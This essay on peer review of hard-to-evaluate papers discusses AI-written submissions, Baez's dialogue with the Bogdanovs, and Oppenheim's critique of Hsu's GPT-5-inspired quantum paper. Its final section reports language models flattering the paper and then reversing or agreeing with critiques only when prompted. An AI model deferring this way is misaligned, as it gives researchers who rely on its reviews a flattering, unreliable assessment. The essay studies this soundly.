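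Referees may also favour the parts of a paper that are easiest to check. W. V. Quine's "Two Dogmas of Empiricism" (1951) is among the most influential philosophy papers of its century, but one reader of Daily Nous doubted that a journal would accept it now, because many people finish it unsure of the steps in its argument. Easwaran replied that a referee should have told Quine to shorten the first four sections and keep the fifth, which describes our beliefs as a connected web. But Easwaran admitted that referees find it easier to engage with arguments than with a new way of seeing something.

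### Charity, and when it is worth the effort

A reviewer with a pile of papers has to decide which to read in full. Much of the effort of a full reading goes into the hard passages. The principle of charity applies there, which means reading the text in the most sensible way its words allow, because authors often leave out things they have thought through.

Whether readers find a text meaningful can depend on how charitably they read it. One of Cohen's examples of unclarifiable writing was a sentence by the French Marxist Étienne Balibar, which called dialectic a form of explanation "specifically adapted to the determinant intervention of class struggle" in history. Frankfurt, in his reply, easily read it as saying that dialectical explanations are supposed to be especially good at showing how class struggle has shaped history. Cohen had read a lot of this kind of Marxism and lost patience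 with it, which may be why he no longer looked for a meaning. Levy makes the general point, in Habgood-Coote's summary, that English-speaking readers may find Derrida or Hegel meaningless because they already have a low opinion of them, rather than the other way round.

A charitable reader assumes that there is a thought to find. With human authors that assumption was usually right, but some philosophers no longer take it for granted. In the comments on Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy*, one describes asking the model Claude to continue half-written papers. Some of the reasoning it produced was hard to follow, and the philosopher had no confidence that it made sense or was worth the struggle. Another commenter used to work at difficult passages, assuming the author must have meant something by them, and now worries about finding out afterwards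 that a model wrote them.

*LLM-generated text is not testimony* gives a more general reason for this reluctance. It argues that readers want to engage with the mind that produced the words, and that a language model's text has no such mind behind it. Whether that is true of models is a hard question, but a reviewer doesn't need to answer it. The decision to persist should depend on how often obscure passages from a given source turn out to make sense once someone has worked through them. That rate could be low for one model and much higher for its successor. A sensible compromise is to work carefully through one hard passage on which the whole argument depends, and use the result to decide whether to go on.

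### Authorship as evidence about evidence

Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher at the University of California, Riverside, argued in July 2026 that journals should reject papers written by AI. As Daily Nous quotes him, he doesn't deny that a good argument is good whoever produced it, but readers have limited time and often work outside their own speciality, so they need evidence about how good a paper's evidence is. Schwitzgebel thinks expert human authorship supplies some, and would do so even if a model had produced exactly the same words.

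Schwitzgebel gives two reasons for trusting the expert more. Experts' choice of words reflects distinctions they may not know they are making, and someone who approves a model's draft has done much less than someone who wrote it, because it is easy to accept a word that is roughly right. Schwitzgebel does not object to every use of AI in writing.

Dale Miller replied that publication may already serve this purpose. Miller thought it helps to know that a competent philosopher wrote a random paper on the internet, but that publication in *Ethics* is such strong evidence in a paper's favor that it hardly matters whether the author is human or an AI. Another commenter answered that published papers vary a great deal, even in the best journals, and that the author has usually thought about the topic far longer than any referee. Miller agreed about authors one already respects, but saw no clear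 reason to prefer an unknown human to an AI.

Miller seems right about readers, but an editor has to decide before the paper has been through review. Editors who reject half or more of their submissions without consulting referees would certainly benefit from some evidence about which ones deserve a referee. But philosophy journals, for the sake of fairness, hide from editors and referees whether the author is a famous professor or a first-year student. Under a ban on AI, they would therefore know only that a human wrote the paper, not that an expert did. Schwitzgebel's argument also assumes that human experts think better than the models do, so it will fail in any area of philosophy where that stops being true.

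In *Publishing Robots*, Eva, Hadsell and Huitt take the opposite view. They hold that journals exist mainly to spread excellent philosophy, and they imagine a philosopher who wakes to find that he has written a superb paper in his sleep. Most people would want the journal to publish it, so how a paper was written seems not to matter. They conclude that if an AI can write an excellent paper, journals should strongly consider publishing it.

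They would still require a human sponsor to read the manuscript, check the citations, submit it openly as AI work and vouch for it. The paper would then go through ordinary review. To keep submissions manageable, they suggest limits such as one sponsored paper per philosopher per year, or three sponsors for each paper. Sponsorship would restore some of the evidence that Schwitzgebel wants, because a named person would be risking some reputation. But that person would be approving sentences that someone else chose, which is the position Schwitzgebel distrusts. Bob's paper is also excellent by stipulation, while an editor would have to find out whether a real submission is any good.

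Two editors who would be happy to publish a good AI paper have seen little sign of one. In the discussion under Daily Nous' *If You Think You’re Refereeing an AI-Written Submission, What Should You Do?*, Easwaran reports suspecting about a dozen submissions of being AI-written and finding only one promising enough to send to a referee. The submissions set up formal machinery at length and never used it, or promised arguments that never came. Daniel Greco describes papers that "go on for pages saying very little". Both editors are describing only papers they suspected, so we can't learn from their accounts how many better ones passed unnoticed.

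### Whether anyone can tell

Eli Alshanetsky agreed with Schwitzgebel about the value of an expert's words but objected that journals cannot verify who chose them. Plagiarism rules work because someone can find the original, whereas a rule against AI text would depend on authors' promises and editors' hunches. Alshanetsky fears that such a rule would favour people who are already trusted. Another commenter thought that journals could still reject the obvious cases and that an announced ban would at least deter some people.

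In an experiment reported in 2023, Schwitzgebel and two colleagues trained GPT-3, a language model from 2020, further on the writings of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, then asked Dennett and the model the same ten questions. Participants tried to pick Dennett's answer from a set of five. Experts on Dennett's work succeeded about half the time, and readers of philosophy blogs did about as well. The model's imitation was impressive for a system that is now very old. But the answers were short, and participants had to recognise Dennett, not tell a sound argument from an empty one.

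More recent evidence is thin. Matthew Braham invited readers of Daily Nous to try a test on hotel reviews and reported that his colleagues had scored between 53 and 66 per cent, where guessing would give about 50. One reader scored 75 per cent without paying full attention, but objected that hotel reviews are formulaic and that longer, more expert writing would be a fairer test. Nobody seems to have run the obvious experiment with full-length philosophy papers, current models and referees who don't know which papers are which.

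In 2026, Daily Nous advised referees who suspect AI text to remember that they may be wrong, or that the author may have declared a permitted use. They should then stop reviewing, because the suspicion could bias the verdict, and send the editor a few of the passages with a short explanation of what seems wrong with them. The post advises against using AI detectors, which are of doubtful accuracy and may breach confidentiality.

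One associate professor became convinced within twenty minutes that a submission was mostly AI-written, but the editor disagreed, and the professor had to write comments for an author who might not exist. Greco has avoided this problem. The suspicious papers Greco has seen had serious substantive faults, so Greco could recommend rejection without mentioning AI.

### Referees who use AI, and a flood of papers

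Referees, too, now come under suspicion of using AI. Daily Nous' *Illicit Use of AI by Philosophers Refereeing for Journals* describes a PhD student who received two reports on a paper. One recommended rejection. The other was detailed and fairly positive and suggested substantial revisions, but the student later came to believe that an AI had written it. AI detectors also flagged it, though that may be weak evidence. Oxford University Press forbids referees to upload manuscripts to AI tools, and Elsevier does not even let them use AI to polish their reports, while Taylor & Francis allows help with the language. Schwitzgebel and Miller both take acceptance to mean that several human experts judged the paper worth reading, which no longer holds if referees ignore these rules.

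Reviewers can also miss things that anyone could look up. In August 2025 the *Journal of Medical Ethics* published an article against the Enhanced Games, a sporting event that permits performance-enhancing drugs. Gibson (2026), in *Trust, Trouble, and Generative Slip-Ups in Academic Philosophy*, recounts how a critic in the rival journal *Bioethics* accused the article of citing some sources that did not exist and others that did not support its claims. An editor of *Bioethics* boasted that its publisher's automatic reference check would have stopped the paper before review. References are one of the few parts of a conceptual paper that can be checked against fact, and checking them first takes little effort.

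Careful reading is harder when there are many papers. arXiv, the server where physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post papers before review, receives more than twenty thousand submissions a month. Philosophy journals get far fewer, but an editor has to judge every one. Ergo, which had the most submissions in the PJIP survey (897), normally allows each author only two a year. Such a cap saves the editors some work, but it delays a prolific author's good papers as well as the weak ones.

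Authors could do some of the sorting themselves. *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn’t real* (2025), by the LessWrong writer eggsyntax, addresses people who believe that they have made a discovery with a chatbot's help. The warning signs include a long conversation in which the model confirms the breakthrough, no previous publications in the field, and a vocabulary of words like "recursive", "fractal" and "quantum". The essay then sets out three checks:

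1. Give the work to a leading model that has no memory of the earlier conversation, without saying whose it is, and ask for a critical assessment. Decide beforehand how much weight the answer will carry, and don't take a bad answer back to the first chatbot, which may well explain it away.
2. Turn the idea into a specific hypothesis, register in advance what it predicts, and run an experiment that could prove it wrong.
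3. Write the shortest and clearest version possible, and only then ask other people for their opinion.

A commenter objected that plenty of good science involves no hypothesis or experiment, and suggested asking instead whether the author knows the current state of the field and has worked to make the idea useful to others in it. The essay's author largely agreed, but feared that anyone already fooled would claim the exemption. With a conceptual question there is no experiment to run, so the commenter's questions have to take its place. The short version then matters more, because the author may first find out while writing it whether there is a claim to defend.

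## Restating a claim to see whether it says anything

If the author hasn't written a short, plain version of the argument, the reviewer can write one. In this restatement test, the reviewer puts the claim in plain words, then checks whether any claim remains and, if so, whether it is trivial, false or substantial. The test has five steps.

1. State the conclusion in one plain sentence.
2. State its denial, and ask whether anyone could hold it.
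3. Name a case that the claim rules out.
4. List the premises, and the step from each one to the conclusion.
5. Put whatever is still unclear to the author, and see whether the answers narrow the meaning or move it.

The denial matters because to assert something is to deny its opposite, as the British philosopher Antony Flew wrote in *Theology & Falsification*, first published in 1950. So if you can't tell what someone is asserting, you can ask what they would accept as counting against it. If they would accept nothing, Flew argued, they haven't asserted anything.

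Denying a claim can also show that it is clear but uninformative, because nobody would consider the denial. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in *Applause Lights*, gives the example "We need to balance the risks and opportunities of AI." The reverse, "We shouldn't balance the risks and opportunities of AI", sounds so odd that the original probably conveys no information. Brown's "not" test, which Cohen passed on, instead catches sentences whose denial sounds just as plausible as the original.

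A reviewer should look for actual opponents before calling a claim trivial. In the comments on *Applause Lights*, one reader pointed out that some people, such as radical pacifists like Gandhi on war, really do refuse to balance risks and opportunities, and another wrote a short speech arguing against balancing them. The opponents' view doesn't have to be true, or even possible. Someone who has never seen the proof could believe that the prime numbers run out, so "there are infinitely many primes" passes the test. Yudkowsky also accepts that an uninformative sentence can usefully introduce a topic if specifics follow, so the test applies to a text's conclusion, not to every sentence.

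When listing the premises, it helps to look for claims the author asserts but doesn't argue for. Dennett, in *Seven Tools for Thinking*, recommends searching a document for the word "surely", which often marks a point the author hoped readers would grant without argument. "Must" and "necessarily" are worth a search too.

### The pendulum and the big bang

A Foucault pendulum is a heavy weight that swings on a long wire. Over several hours, the plane of its swing turns relative to the floor because the Earth is rotating. Baez describes calculating how fast the plane turns as a standard textbook exercise. But Igor Bogdanov's "Topological Origin of Inertia", one of the papers that passed peer review, claimed that neither classical nor relativistic mechanics could explain the pendulum satisfactorily. It concluded that the plane of oscillation is "necessarily aligned with the initial singularity",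 meaning the big bang. This was meant to help explain inertia, the tendency of objects to keep moving as they are.

Baez asked how a plane could be aligned with the big bang, which happened everywhere and so does not lie in any particular direction. The brothers replied that this was exactly their view. Baez (2002), in *Dialog with the Bogdanovs (Part 2)*, answered on 3 November that the statement was then "at best" vacuous. He also asked about the theory behind it. The brothers had written that "at 0 scale" the observables, the quantities a physicist could measure, must be replaced by geometrical objects called homology cycles, and that this produced a "deep correspondence" between two kinds of theory. Baez wanted to know five things:

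- what "0 scale" meant
- which theory the observables belonged to
- why they had to be replaced, and how
- which two theories corresponded
- what any of this had to do with a pendulum

Some of the answers narrowed the meaning. "0 scale" meant the big bang, where the size of the universe in the standard equations goes to zero. The observables belonged to N = 2 supergravity, a specific theory of gravity. Baez accepted both points as clear.

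Other answers, which Baez reproduced in Part 3 of the dialog, only added vocabulary. The brothers said that the observables were "suppressed" at 0 scale and had to be replaced by "pseudo observables". When Baez asked for the details of the correspondence, they labelled the observables O1, O2 and so on. He objected in Part 4 that no one could tell from the labels which observables these were, or which cycle went with which. He also reminded the brothers that they had not yet answered his question about the pendulum.

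Meanwhile, the meaning of "aligned" kept changing. The brothers first explained that the plane "conserves the initial singularity S for inertial reference". Baez knew what it meant for nuclear fusion to conserve electric charge, but not what it meant for a plane to conserve something. In a reply of 6 November, which appears in Part 5, the brothers admitted that talk of conserving the singularity "does not make much sense" and said they had meant that the plane keeps its initial orientation. Five days later, they wrote that the big bang occurred everywhere and so the plane intersects it "everywhere". But a plane can intersect something while its orientation changes, just as a revolving door always passes through its own axis as it turns. The later answer therefore replaced the earlier claim instead of clarifying it.

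On 21 November, in Part 6, Baez took the simplest version that the brothers had offered and reduced it in three stages:

1. The big bang happened everywhere, so the plane of any swinging pendulum can be said to intersect it.
2. If it happened everywhere, then every point counts as a place where it happened. To intersect the big bang, a plane only needs to have a point on it, so the claim is that the plane of any pendulum contains some point.
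3. This has nothing to do with pendulums either. What remains is "Any plane contains a point."

No pendulum could behave in a way that contradicts the claim that its plane of swing is aligned with the big bang, and nobody could believe the opposite. A tabletop is aligned with the big bang in the same sense. Baez remarked that this alignment is unlikely to explain the origin of inertia.

The reduction seems fair. Baez dropped the paper's technical terms, such as "instantons", but the brothers' own simple explanation hadn't used them either. He asked them to say if the passage meant something more substantial, and added that the newsgroup's readers could follow technical details and were eager to see some. When he had asked them to demonstrate a related claim, they had answered that their arguments were very long and referred him to five chapters of Grichka's thesis, which was in French. Baez,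 who doesn't read French, replied that he was trying to understand their published papers and shouldn't need an unpublished one. According to his later account, the discussion "eventually fizzled out" while the brothers were defending their use of basic mathematical terms. So "Any plane contains a point" is the best reading anyone found, but the brothers aren't known to have accepted it.

Russell Blackadar, another member of the newsgroup, had already given a reason to reject a more exciting reading, that the plane does not turn relative to the stars because it is somehow anchored to the big bang. He pointed out that it does turn in Paris, where Foucault gave his famous demonstration. The plane takes about 32 hours there to go round once relative to the floor, whereas a plane fixed relative to the stars would take about 24, the same as the Earth. The brothers' answer of 11 November did include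 the words "at the pole", where a pendulum's plane does stay fixed relative to the stars, but ordinary mechanics predicts this without invoking the big bang.

### Five results and a contradiction

Urs Schreiber tried to list the premises and steps of the brothers' papers as a whole. Schreiber (2004), in *Sigh*, reprints the attempt, which starts from a formula called the partition function:

Z(β) = Tr(exp(−βH))

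Physicists use it to work out how a system behaves at a given temperature. It adds up all the states the system can be in and gives each one a weight that depends on its energy. As before, H stands for energy and β for the inverse of temperature. Schreiber thought the argument went like this:

- **A.** Set β to zero. Every weight becomes 1, H disappears from the formula, and Z(0) = Tr(1) is left. Setting H to zero gives the same expression, and H is zero in a topological field theory. So any theory with β at zero is a topological field theory.
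- **B.** In the standard model of the big bang, β goes to zero as the size of the universe does. So, by A, a topological field theory describes the big bang.
- **C.** A topological field theory needs a Riemannian metric, which is a rule for measuring distances that treats time like another direction in space.
- **D.** So the metric of spacetime at the big bang must be Riemannian.
- **E.** But the standard model assumes from the start that the metric is pseudo-Riemannian, with time counting differently from space. To escape the contradiction, suppose that quantum effects make the metric fluctuate between the two kinds.

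The argument already fails at step A, because H, whatever its value, drops out of the formula at β = 0. A referee for *Classical and Quantum Gravity* had asked for more analysis of that step.

The contradiction between D and the starting assumption should have been a warning that either a premise was false or one of the steps was bad. As Schreiber reconstructs it, the brothers kept all the steps and added a new hypothesis. Many physicists expect the classical picture of spacetime to break down near the big bang, so E is not absurd as a guess. But the only reason given for it here is a contradiction produced by the mistake in A.

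The brothers thanked Schreiber personally, called the summary "very accurate" and told him that he was among the few who really understood the big picture of their work. Schreiber seems to have met a standard that Dennett recommends and credits to the psychologist Anatol Rapoport, that before criticising people you should restate their position so well that they thank you for it. The brothers then used an altered version of the summary in their book *Avant le Big Bang*, and left out Schreiber's judgement that none of it was valid reasoning.

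This case suggests that bad conceptual work need not be meaningless. Cohen's charge of unclarifiable unclarity does not hold against the papers' main line of thought, because Schreiber clarified it and the authors recognised the result. It may hold for the pendulum, which Schreiber could not fit in anywhere. A patient reader could recover ideas from the papers, but those ideas did not form a valid argument. A referee who has struggled with a paper for days may be so relieved to understand it that they give too little thought to whether it is right.

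### Claims with two readings

Dennett calls sentences like the one about the pendulum "deepities". A deepity seems both true and important because it is ambiguous. It has one reading that is true but trivial and another that is false but would be earth-shaking if it were true, and a careless listener takes the truth from the first and the importance from the second. Dennett's example is "Love is just a word". This is trivially true of the word "love", but false of love itself, which may be an emotion or a relationship but isn't a word.

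The philosopher Nicholas Shackel had earlier called such a sentence a "Troll's Truism". His example, in a post on the blog Practical Ethics, is "morality is socially constructed". This sounds like a radical claim about right and wrong until the speaker explains that "morality" here means our beliefs about right and wrong. Society obviously shapes those beliefs, if only because we learn many of them through language. Slate Star Codex's *All In All, Another Brick In The Motte* (2014) makes the same point about "reality is socially constructed", which is uncontroversial if it means that people from one culture might class a bluish-green as blue and people from another might class it as green.

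Shackel is better known for the "motte and bailey". In a medieval castle, the bailey was a pleasant area of land behind a ditch, and the motte was a mound with a dank stone tower. The owners lived in the bailey and retreated to the tower under attack. The bailey stands for the bold claims people want to make, and the motte for the dull ones they fall back on when someone objects. Once the objector leaves, they return to the bold claims.

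A deepity is a single ambiguous sentence, but a motte and bailey can run through a whole book even if none of its sentences is ambiguous. Shackel insists that it is a doctrine, meaning a body of claims, and not a fallacy. The fallacy is offering the arguments for the modest claims as if they supported the bold ones. In a paper, the bold claim is likely to be in the title and abstract and the modest one in the section that replies to objections, so a reviewer should compare the two.

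Redefining a word can have the same effect. Shackel accuses Michel Foucault of doing this by identifying "truth" with power. If "truth" has its usual meaning, the theory is radical and, Shackel argues, false. Defenders answer that Foucault used the word in a special sense. Shackel replies that the statements may then be true, but they aren't the theory of truth that readers were promised. Whether or not this is fair to Foucault, a reviewer can test any redefinition by replacing the word with an invented one throughout the argument. If the conclusion is no longer interesting, the interest came from the ordinary meaning, which the author has given up.

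Critics can exploit an ambiguity as well as authors can. A commenter on Shackel's post quoted an older description of the same trick, the "two-step of terrific triviality", and added that opponents of postmodernism perform it as often as postmodernists do. Shackel doubted that, but a hostile reader can still attribute the absurd reading to an author who meant only the sensible one. A fair critic asks the author which reading they are defending, then rereads the conclusion using that reading. If the author is happy with the modest claim and the conclusion needs nothing stronger, the author has done nothing wrong.

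Sometimes an author retreats from a claim in many small steps. In Flew's paper, two explorers find flowers growing in a jungle clearing, and one of them decides that a gardener must tend it. They keep watch, put up an electric fence and patrol with bloodhounds, but never detect anyone. The believer concludes that the gardener is invisible, then that he also can't be touched or smelled. The sceptic finally asks how such a gardener differs from no gardener at all. Flew called this "death by a thousand qualifications". He did not object to qualifications as such. H. G. Wells's invisible man could not be seen, but people could still smell and touch him, so the claim that he was in the room ruled something out. After each clarification, the reviewer should therefore try again to name a case that the claim rules out.

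### Ideas that cannot yet be put plainly

Some good ideas would have failed this test when they were new. To find the slope of the curve y = x², Isaac Newton would let x grow by a tiny amount o, so that y grows by 2xo + o². Dividing by o gives 2x + o, and dropping the leftover o gives a slope of 2x. In 1734 the philosopher George Berkeley pointed out that o has to be nonzero when you divide by it and zero when you drop it. He was right, and mathematicians didn't have a satisfactory account of the method until the nineteenth century. A reviewer who listed Newton's premises would have found a contradiction in them, as Schreiber did in the Bogdanov papers.

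Newton could give worked examples. For the curve y = x², his method gives a slope of 6 at x = 3. Anyone who doubts this can calculate the average slope between x = 3 and x = 3.001, which is 6.001, then move the points closer together and see the average approach 6. People could check the method's results this way long before anyone could properly explain why it worked.

A reviewer who can't get a plain statement can therefore ask for one worked case instead. In a passage reproduced in Human Transit's *Quote of the week* (2015), Dennett says that when the physicist Richard Feynman listened to a talk in a field he didn't know well, he liked to ask the speaker for "a really simple example", and became suspicious if there wasn't one. Baez wanted much the same thing when he asked which observable went with which cycle, and a single pair would have been a start.

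People could check Newton's slopes against known answers, but nobody can check a worked case that way on a conceptual question. The worked case still shows what the author thinks the claim implies in one particular situation, which gives a critic something definite to disagree with. An author's failure to produce one is a reason to suspect the claim but not to dismiss it, since some people are bad at thinking of examples on the spot.

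A plain restatement can also lose technical content. Baez had to explain to the brothers that a theory with H equal to zero is completely different from something that is independent of H. In everyday English, both might be described as "energy plays no part". A reviewer who paraphrased the papers that way would lose the distinction that shows what is wrong with them. The restatement should be as plain as possible while keeping every distinction the argument depends on, even if that means leaving some symbols in.

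Reviewers can misreport people too. Yudkowsky's essay opens with an exchange in which Cascio, a speaker who had called for "democratic" development of AI, could not say how it would settle conflicts. Cascio objected in the comments that the essay left out important parts of his replies, including his point that this was an unsolved problem people needed to work on. Yudkowsky acknowledged that the event had not gone exactly as he remembered it. Reviewers would catch most mistakes of this kind if they showed the author their restatement before criticising it.

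Another objection is that some authors aren't trying to assert anything. The philosopher R. M. Hare replied to Flew that religious utterances express a general attitude, which he called a "blik", and so evidence can't refute them. Perhaps some philosophy likewise offers a new way of looking at a subject, which a list of premises wouldn't capture. A reviewer can accept that and ask what someone who adopted the outlook would do or notice differently. But if the author also claims to have established something, as the Bogdanovs did, the reviewer is entitled to ask for the argument.

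A reviewer can reasonably suspend judgement while the author's answers are still narrowing the claim, or when the judgement depends on mathematics that a colleague knows but the reviewer doesn't. An author who has a convincing worked case but can't yet state the general idea also deserves some patience. A new idea can be half-formed and still coherent. The string theorist Steve Giddings, whom Baez quotes from the *New York Times*, said that even confused researchers with a partial understanding should offer explanations with "some element of logic and consistency".

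Patience is harder to justify once a claim's meaning has changed several times. Baez could not prove that the sentence about the pendulum had no good idea behind it, but he had asked what it meant in three posts over eighteen days. By then it was reasonable to judge the sentence by the best reading anyone, including its author, had offered.

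## Checking that an argument answers its own question

A claim can survive a plain restatement and still have no support, because its argument is about something else. A dependence check can often reveal this. The reviewer changes the feature the argument is supposed to be about, keeps everything else the same, and sees whether the verdict changes.

You would test a gas detector in much the same way, by trying it in rooms with and without gas. If it beeps in every warm room and no cold one, whether or not there is gas, it is detecting heat. The *Physics Letters B* paper based on an idea from GPT-5 had this kind of fault, and both sides of the dispute explained their reasoning in enough detail for others to follow.

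### What Hsu wanted to know

In quantum mechanics, a rule called the Hamiltonian determines how the state of a system changes over time. Ordinary quantum mechanics is linear, meaning the Hamiltonian doesn't depend on the state. If a particle is in a combination of two states, such as being here and being there, each part develops as it would alone. In a nonlinear theory the Hamiltonian does depend on the state, so the two parts can affect each other. The physicist Steven Weinberg proposed such a theory in 1989.

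Linear and nonlinear theories can each be local or nonlocal. A local Hamiltonian is a sum of terms that each depend only on what is at a single point in space. A nonlocal Hamiltonian includes terms that link distant points.

In *Relativistic Covariance and Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics* (2025), Stephen Hsu, a physicist at Michigan State University, asked when nonlinear changes to quantum theory conflict with relativity. He had been testing how well language models understood a paper on nonlinear quantum mechanics that he co-wrote in 2014. According to his *Theoretical Physics with Generative AI*, GPT-5 summarised the old paper perfectly and then proposed a new approach, using a formalism that Sin-Itiro Tomonaga and Julian Schwinger had developed decades earlier.

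Relativity has no single "now". Physicists can slice spacetime into successive moments in many ways, and their predictions shouldn't depend on the choice. In the Tomonaga–Schwinger formalism, you can push a slice forward a little at one place at a time. Take two points x and y, too far apart for light to get from one to the other. Pushing the slice forward at x and then at y should give the same state as doing it in the opposite order. For a linear theory this means that

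[H(x), H(y)] = 0

where H(x) is the Hamiltonian's contribution at x. The square brackets stand for H(x)H(y) − H(y)H(x), which is zero when the order makes no difference. Hsu's paper adds a contribution N that depends on the state, and the condition becomes

[H(x) + N(x), H(y) + N(y)] + iħ(δ_y N(x) − δ_x N(y)) = 0

The term δ_y N(x) is the amount by which N at x changes when the slice moves forward at y. It appears because moving the slice changes the state, and N depends on the state.

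Hsu applied this criterion to three nonlinear theories. The first was a local theory of Weinberg's type, in which N at each point depends on the average value of some quantity at that same point. It satisfied the criterion as long as operations at distant points could still be done in either order, a condition known as microcausality. The second theory, in which N at x depends on averages at other points, failed. The third, which the physicists Kaplan and Rajendran had designed so that no influence could travel faster than light, also failed. In their theory, N at x depends only on averages in the past of x.

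### Oppenheim's six cases

Jonathan Oppenheim, a physicist at University College London, paired each of Hsu's nonlinear Hamiltonians with a linear one. The table gives his verdicts on all six, as reported in *Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics and Artificial Intelligence* (Oppenheim, 2025). O and P are quantities at a point, ⟨O⟩ is the average of O in the current state, and the factor G is zero unless y lies in the past of x.

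| How the Hamiltonian is built | Linear version | Nonlinear version |
|---|---|---|
| Local | O(x): passes | ⟨O(x)⟩O(x): passes |
| Nonlocal | O(y)P(x): fails | ⟨O(y)⟩P(x): fails |
| Nonlocal, linking a point only to its past | G(x,y)O(y)P(x): fails | G(x,y)⟨O(y)⟩P(x): fails |

Whether a Hamiltonian meets the criterion never depends on making it nonlinear, only on making it nonlocal. So the criterion tests for nonlocality, and ordinary linear theories can fail it too.

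Hsu's paper contained only the nonlinear versions, so something other than nonlinearity must have made the verdicts on its three theories differ. A careful reader could have noticed this without knowing much physics. The chapter list for *Theoretical Physics With Generative AI*, an episode of Hsu's podcast *Manifold*, describes the Kaplan–Rajendran theory as a "referee-driven test case". If a referee did ask for it, the request was sensible, but the theory is both nonlinear and nonlocal, so its failure couldn't show which feature was responsible. A linear, nonlocal Hamiltonian would have been more informative.

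Oppenheim also missed the problem at first. In the original version of *We are in the era of Science Slop* (2025), he called the paper unnecessary because other physicists had answered its question 35 years earlier, but he found no reason to think it was wrong. After looking more closely, he updated the post to say that the criterion had nothing to do with nonlinearity. Even a sceptical expert can check a paper for mistakes and novelty before asking whether its test measures what it is supposed to.

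### Alice and Bob

Nicolas Gisin and Joseph Polchinski gave the earlier answer. Oppenheim illustrates it with two distant experimenters, Alice and Bob, who each hold one particle of an entangled pair. If one particle's spin is up, the other's is down. Bob's spin, Z, is +1 for up and −1 for down. Suppose his Hamiltonian contains a term of Weinberg's type, λ⟨Z⟩Z, where λ is a fixed number.

1. Before any measurement, Bob's particle is equally likely to turn out up or down. The average ⟨Z⟩ is 0, so the term vanishes.
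2. Alice measures her particle and finds it up.
3. Bob's particle is now down, so ⟨Z⟩ is −1 and the term becomes −λZ.

Alice's measurement has changed Bob's Hamiltonian instantly, however far away Bob is. Gisin proved that people could use such changes to send messages faster than light.

This argument passes the dependence check. If the linear term λZ replaces λ⟨Z⟩Z, Bob's Hamiltonian is the same before and after Alice's measurement. Her measurement also makes no difference to Bob if two unrelated particles replace the entangled pair. The argument therefore needs both nonlinearity and entanglement, whereas Hsu's criterion involves neither entanglement nor measurement.

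### What the paper concedes

Hsu calls the conditions "necessary", so a theory could satisfy them and still conflict with relativity. Hsu also concedes in the conclusion that the local Weinberg theory "may formally satisfy these conditions" if microcausality holds. That much would be a modest and defensible result. But Hsu claims in the abstract that nonlinear modifications lead to violations of the conditions, and supports this by arguing that nonlinear evolution destroys microcausality.

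This extra step does depend on nonlinearity, so it passes the dependence check, and critics had to look for an ordinary mistake. Kajuri, also a physicist, argues in *AI's First Physics Paper* that Hsu's reasoning shows only that microcausality may fail under nonlinear evolution, not that it does. Kajuri suspects that it survives when the nonlinearity is local.

*Comment on "Relativistic covariance and nonlinear quantum mechanics"* (Diósi, 2026) gives a proof that the local nonlinear theory satisfies the criterion. Diósi traces Hsu's error to using one state-dependent transformation for both the state and the fields. In the standard treatment, operations at distant points can still be done in either order. Hsu had also cited the 2014 paper, which found that nonlinear evolution instantly entangles distant systems. Diósi replies that the nonlinearity in that paper was itself nonlocal, so this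 evidence had the same problem as the criterion.

### The replies

Hsu replied to Oppenheim in the comments on the blog post. He asked whether Oppenheim thought the Kaplan–Rajendran theory escaped Gisin and Polchinski's argument, as its authors believe, and noted that the theory fails the new conditions, perhaps because they "are more powerful than you think". He added that physicists still propose nonlinear theories and that these are notoriously hard to prove impossible. This is a fair answer to the charge that the paper was unnecessary, but it doesn't answer the objection about locality, because the Kaplan–Rajendran theory is nonlocal too.

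Kajuri accepts Oppenheim's objection but judges the paper more favourably. If every sensible theory has to satisfy the criterion, then failing it counts against a theory, whatever the cause. Kaplan and Rajendran's nonlocality is in the averages, where it is easy to overlook, and Kajuri thinks that ruling out their theory may be the paper's most important result. This is a good defence of the narrower claim that a particular theory fails. The dependence check doesn't count against that claim, only against blaming the failure on nonlinearity.

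Kajuri's biggest worry is about the formalism. In the 1990s, Charles Torre and Madhavan Varadarajan showed that the formalism has problems in realistic numbers of dimensions, even for the simplest quantum field. GPT-5's output had not included this result. Hsu replied that the problems arise only between distant slices and that small steps are still well defined, but he and Kajuri did not settle the point.

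Oppenheim and Diósi agree that the local nonlinear theory passes the criterion but disagree about what that means. Oppenheim thinks the theory's faster-than-light messages violate relativity, and that the criterion therefore misses a violation. Diósi separates covariance, which requires the evolution to be the same however one slices spacetime, from causality, which requires that no message travel faster than light. He thinks the theory satisfies covariance but violates causality. If he is right, the criterion tests for covariance, as Hsu intended, but Hsu's conclusion is mistaken. On either view, the criterion gives no reason to blame nonlinearity.

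Most recently, Fedida and Kent (2026), in *A relativistic gravitisation of quantum theory?*, regard Hsu's analysis as "rebutted" by Oppenheim and Diósi. Fedida and Kent also describe a nonlinear theory of gravity that they argue does not allow faster-than-light messages. In their theory, a measurement changes the state only where light from the measurement could have arrived, so Alice could not affect Bob's Hamiltonian instantly. If they are right, Gisin and Polchinski's argument depends on an assumption about measurement as well as on nonlinearity.

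Their calculation may also affect the table. In their theory, gravity at x depends only on the past of x, and they find that pushing the slice forward at a distant y changes nothing at x, so the theory passes. Gravity in Kaplan and Rajendran's theory also depends only on the past, so Hsu's verdict on it may need to be rechecked. The two local entries would stay the same.

In *Theoretical Physics Slop*, the mathematical physicist Peter Woit took Oppenheim's finding to show that the paper was "nonsense". One commenter found the word harsh, and another defended it, arguing that a paper is nonsense if it claims to show one thing while testing for another. But the paper's criterion has a clear meaning and gives definite verdicts, so a referee told to look for nonsense would probably have let the paper through.

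### How language models reviewed the paper

Oppenheim also asked several models to review Hsu's paper. Gemini 3 called it a breakthrough, then reversed its assessment as soon as he mentioned the earlier work. GPT-5.1 pointed out without prompting that the paper made no new contribution. But Gemini 3, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 all failed to notice that the criterion tested for the wrong feature, and they acknowledged the flaw only after explicit prompting. GPT-5.1 then described Oppenheim's challenge as "exactly the right one".

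That agreement is weak evidence of understanding, because a model might accept a bad objection just as readily. Oppenheim reports a similar case involving a *Nature* paper in which Aziz and Howl claim that classical gravity can produce entanglement. He told a model to expect at least two significant mistakes in the paper, but it did not find them. After reading a critique he had co-written, it agreed that the paper was fatally flawed. He could have tested whether the model was judging the critique or just deferring to it by giving it a second critique that was plausible but wrong.

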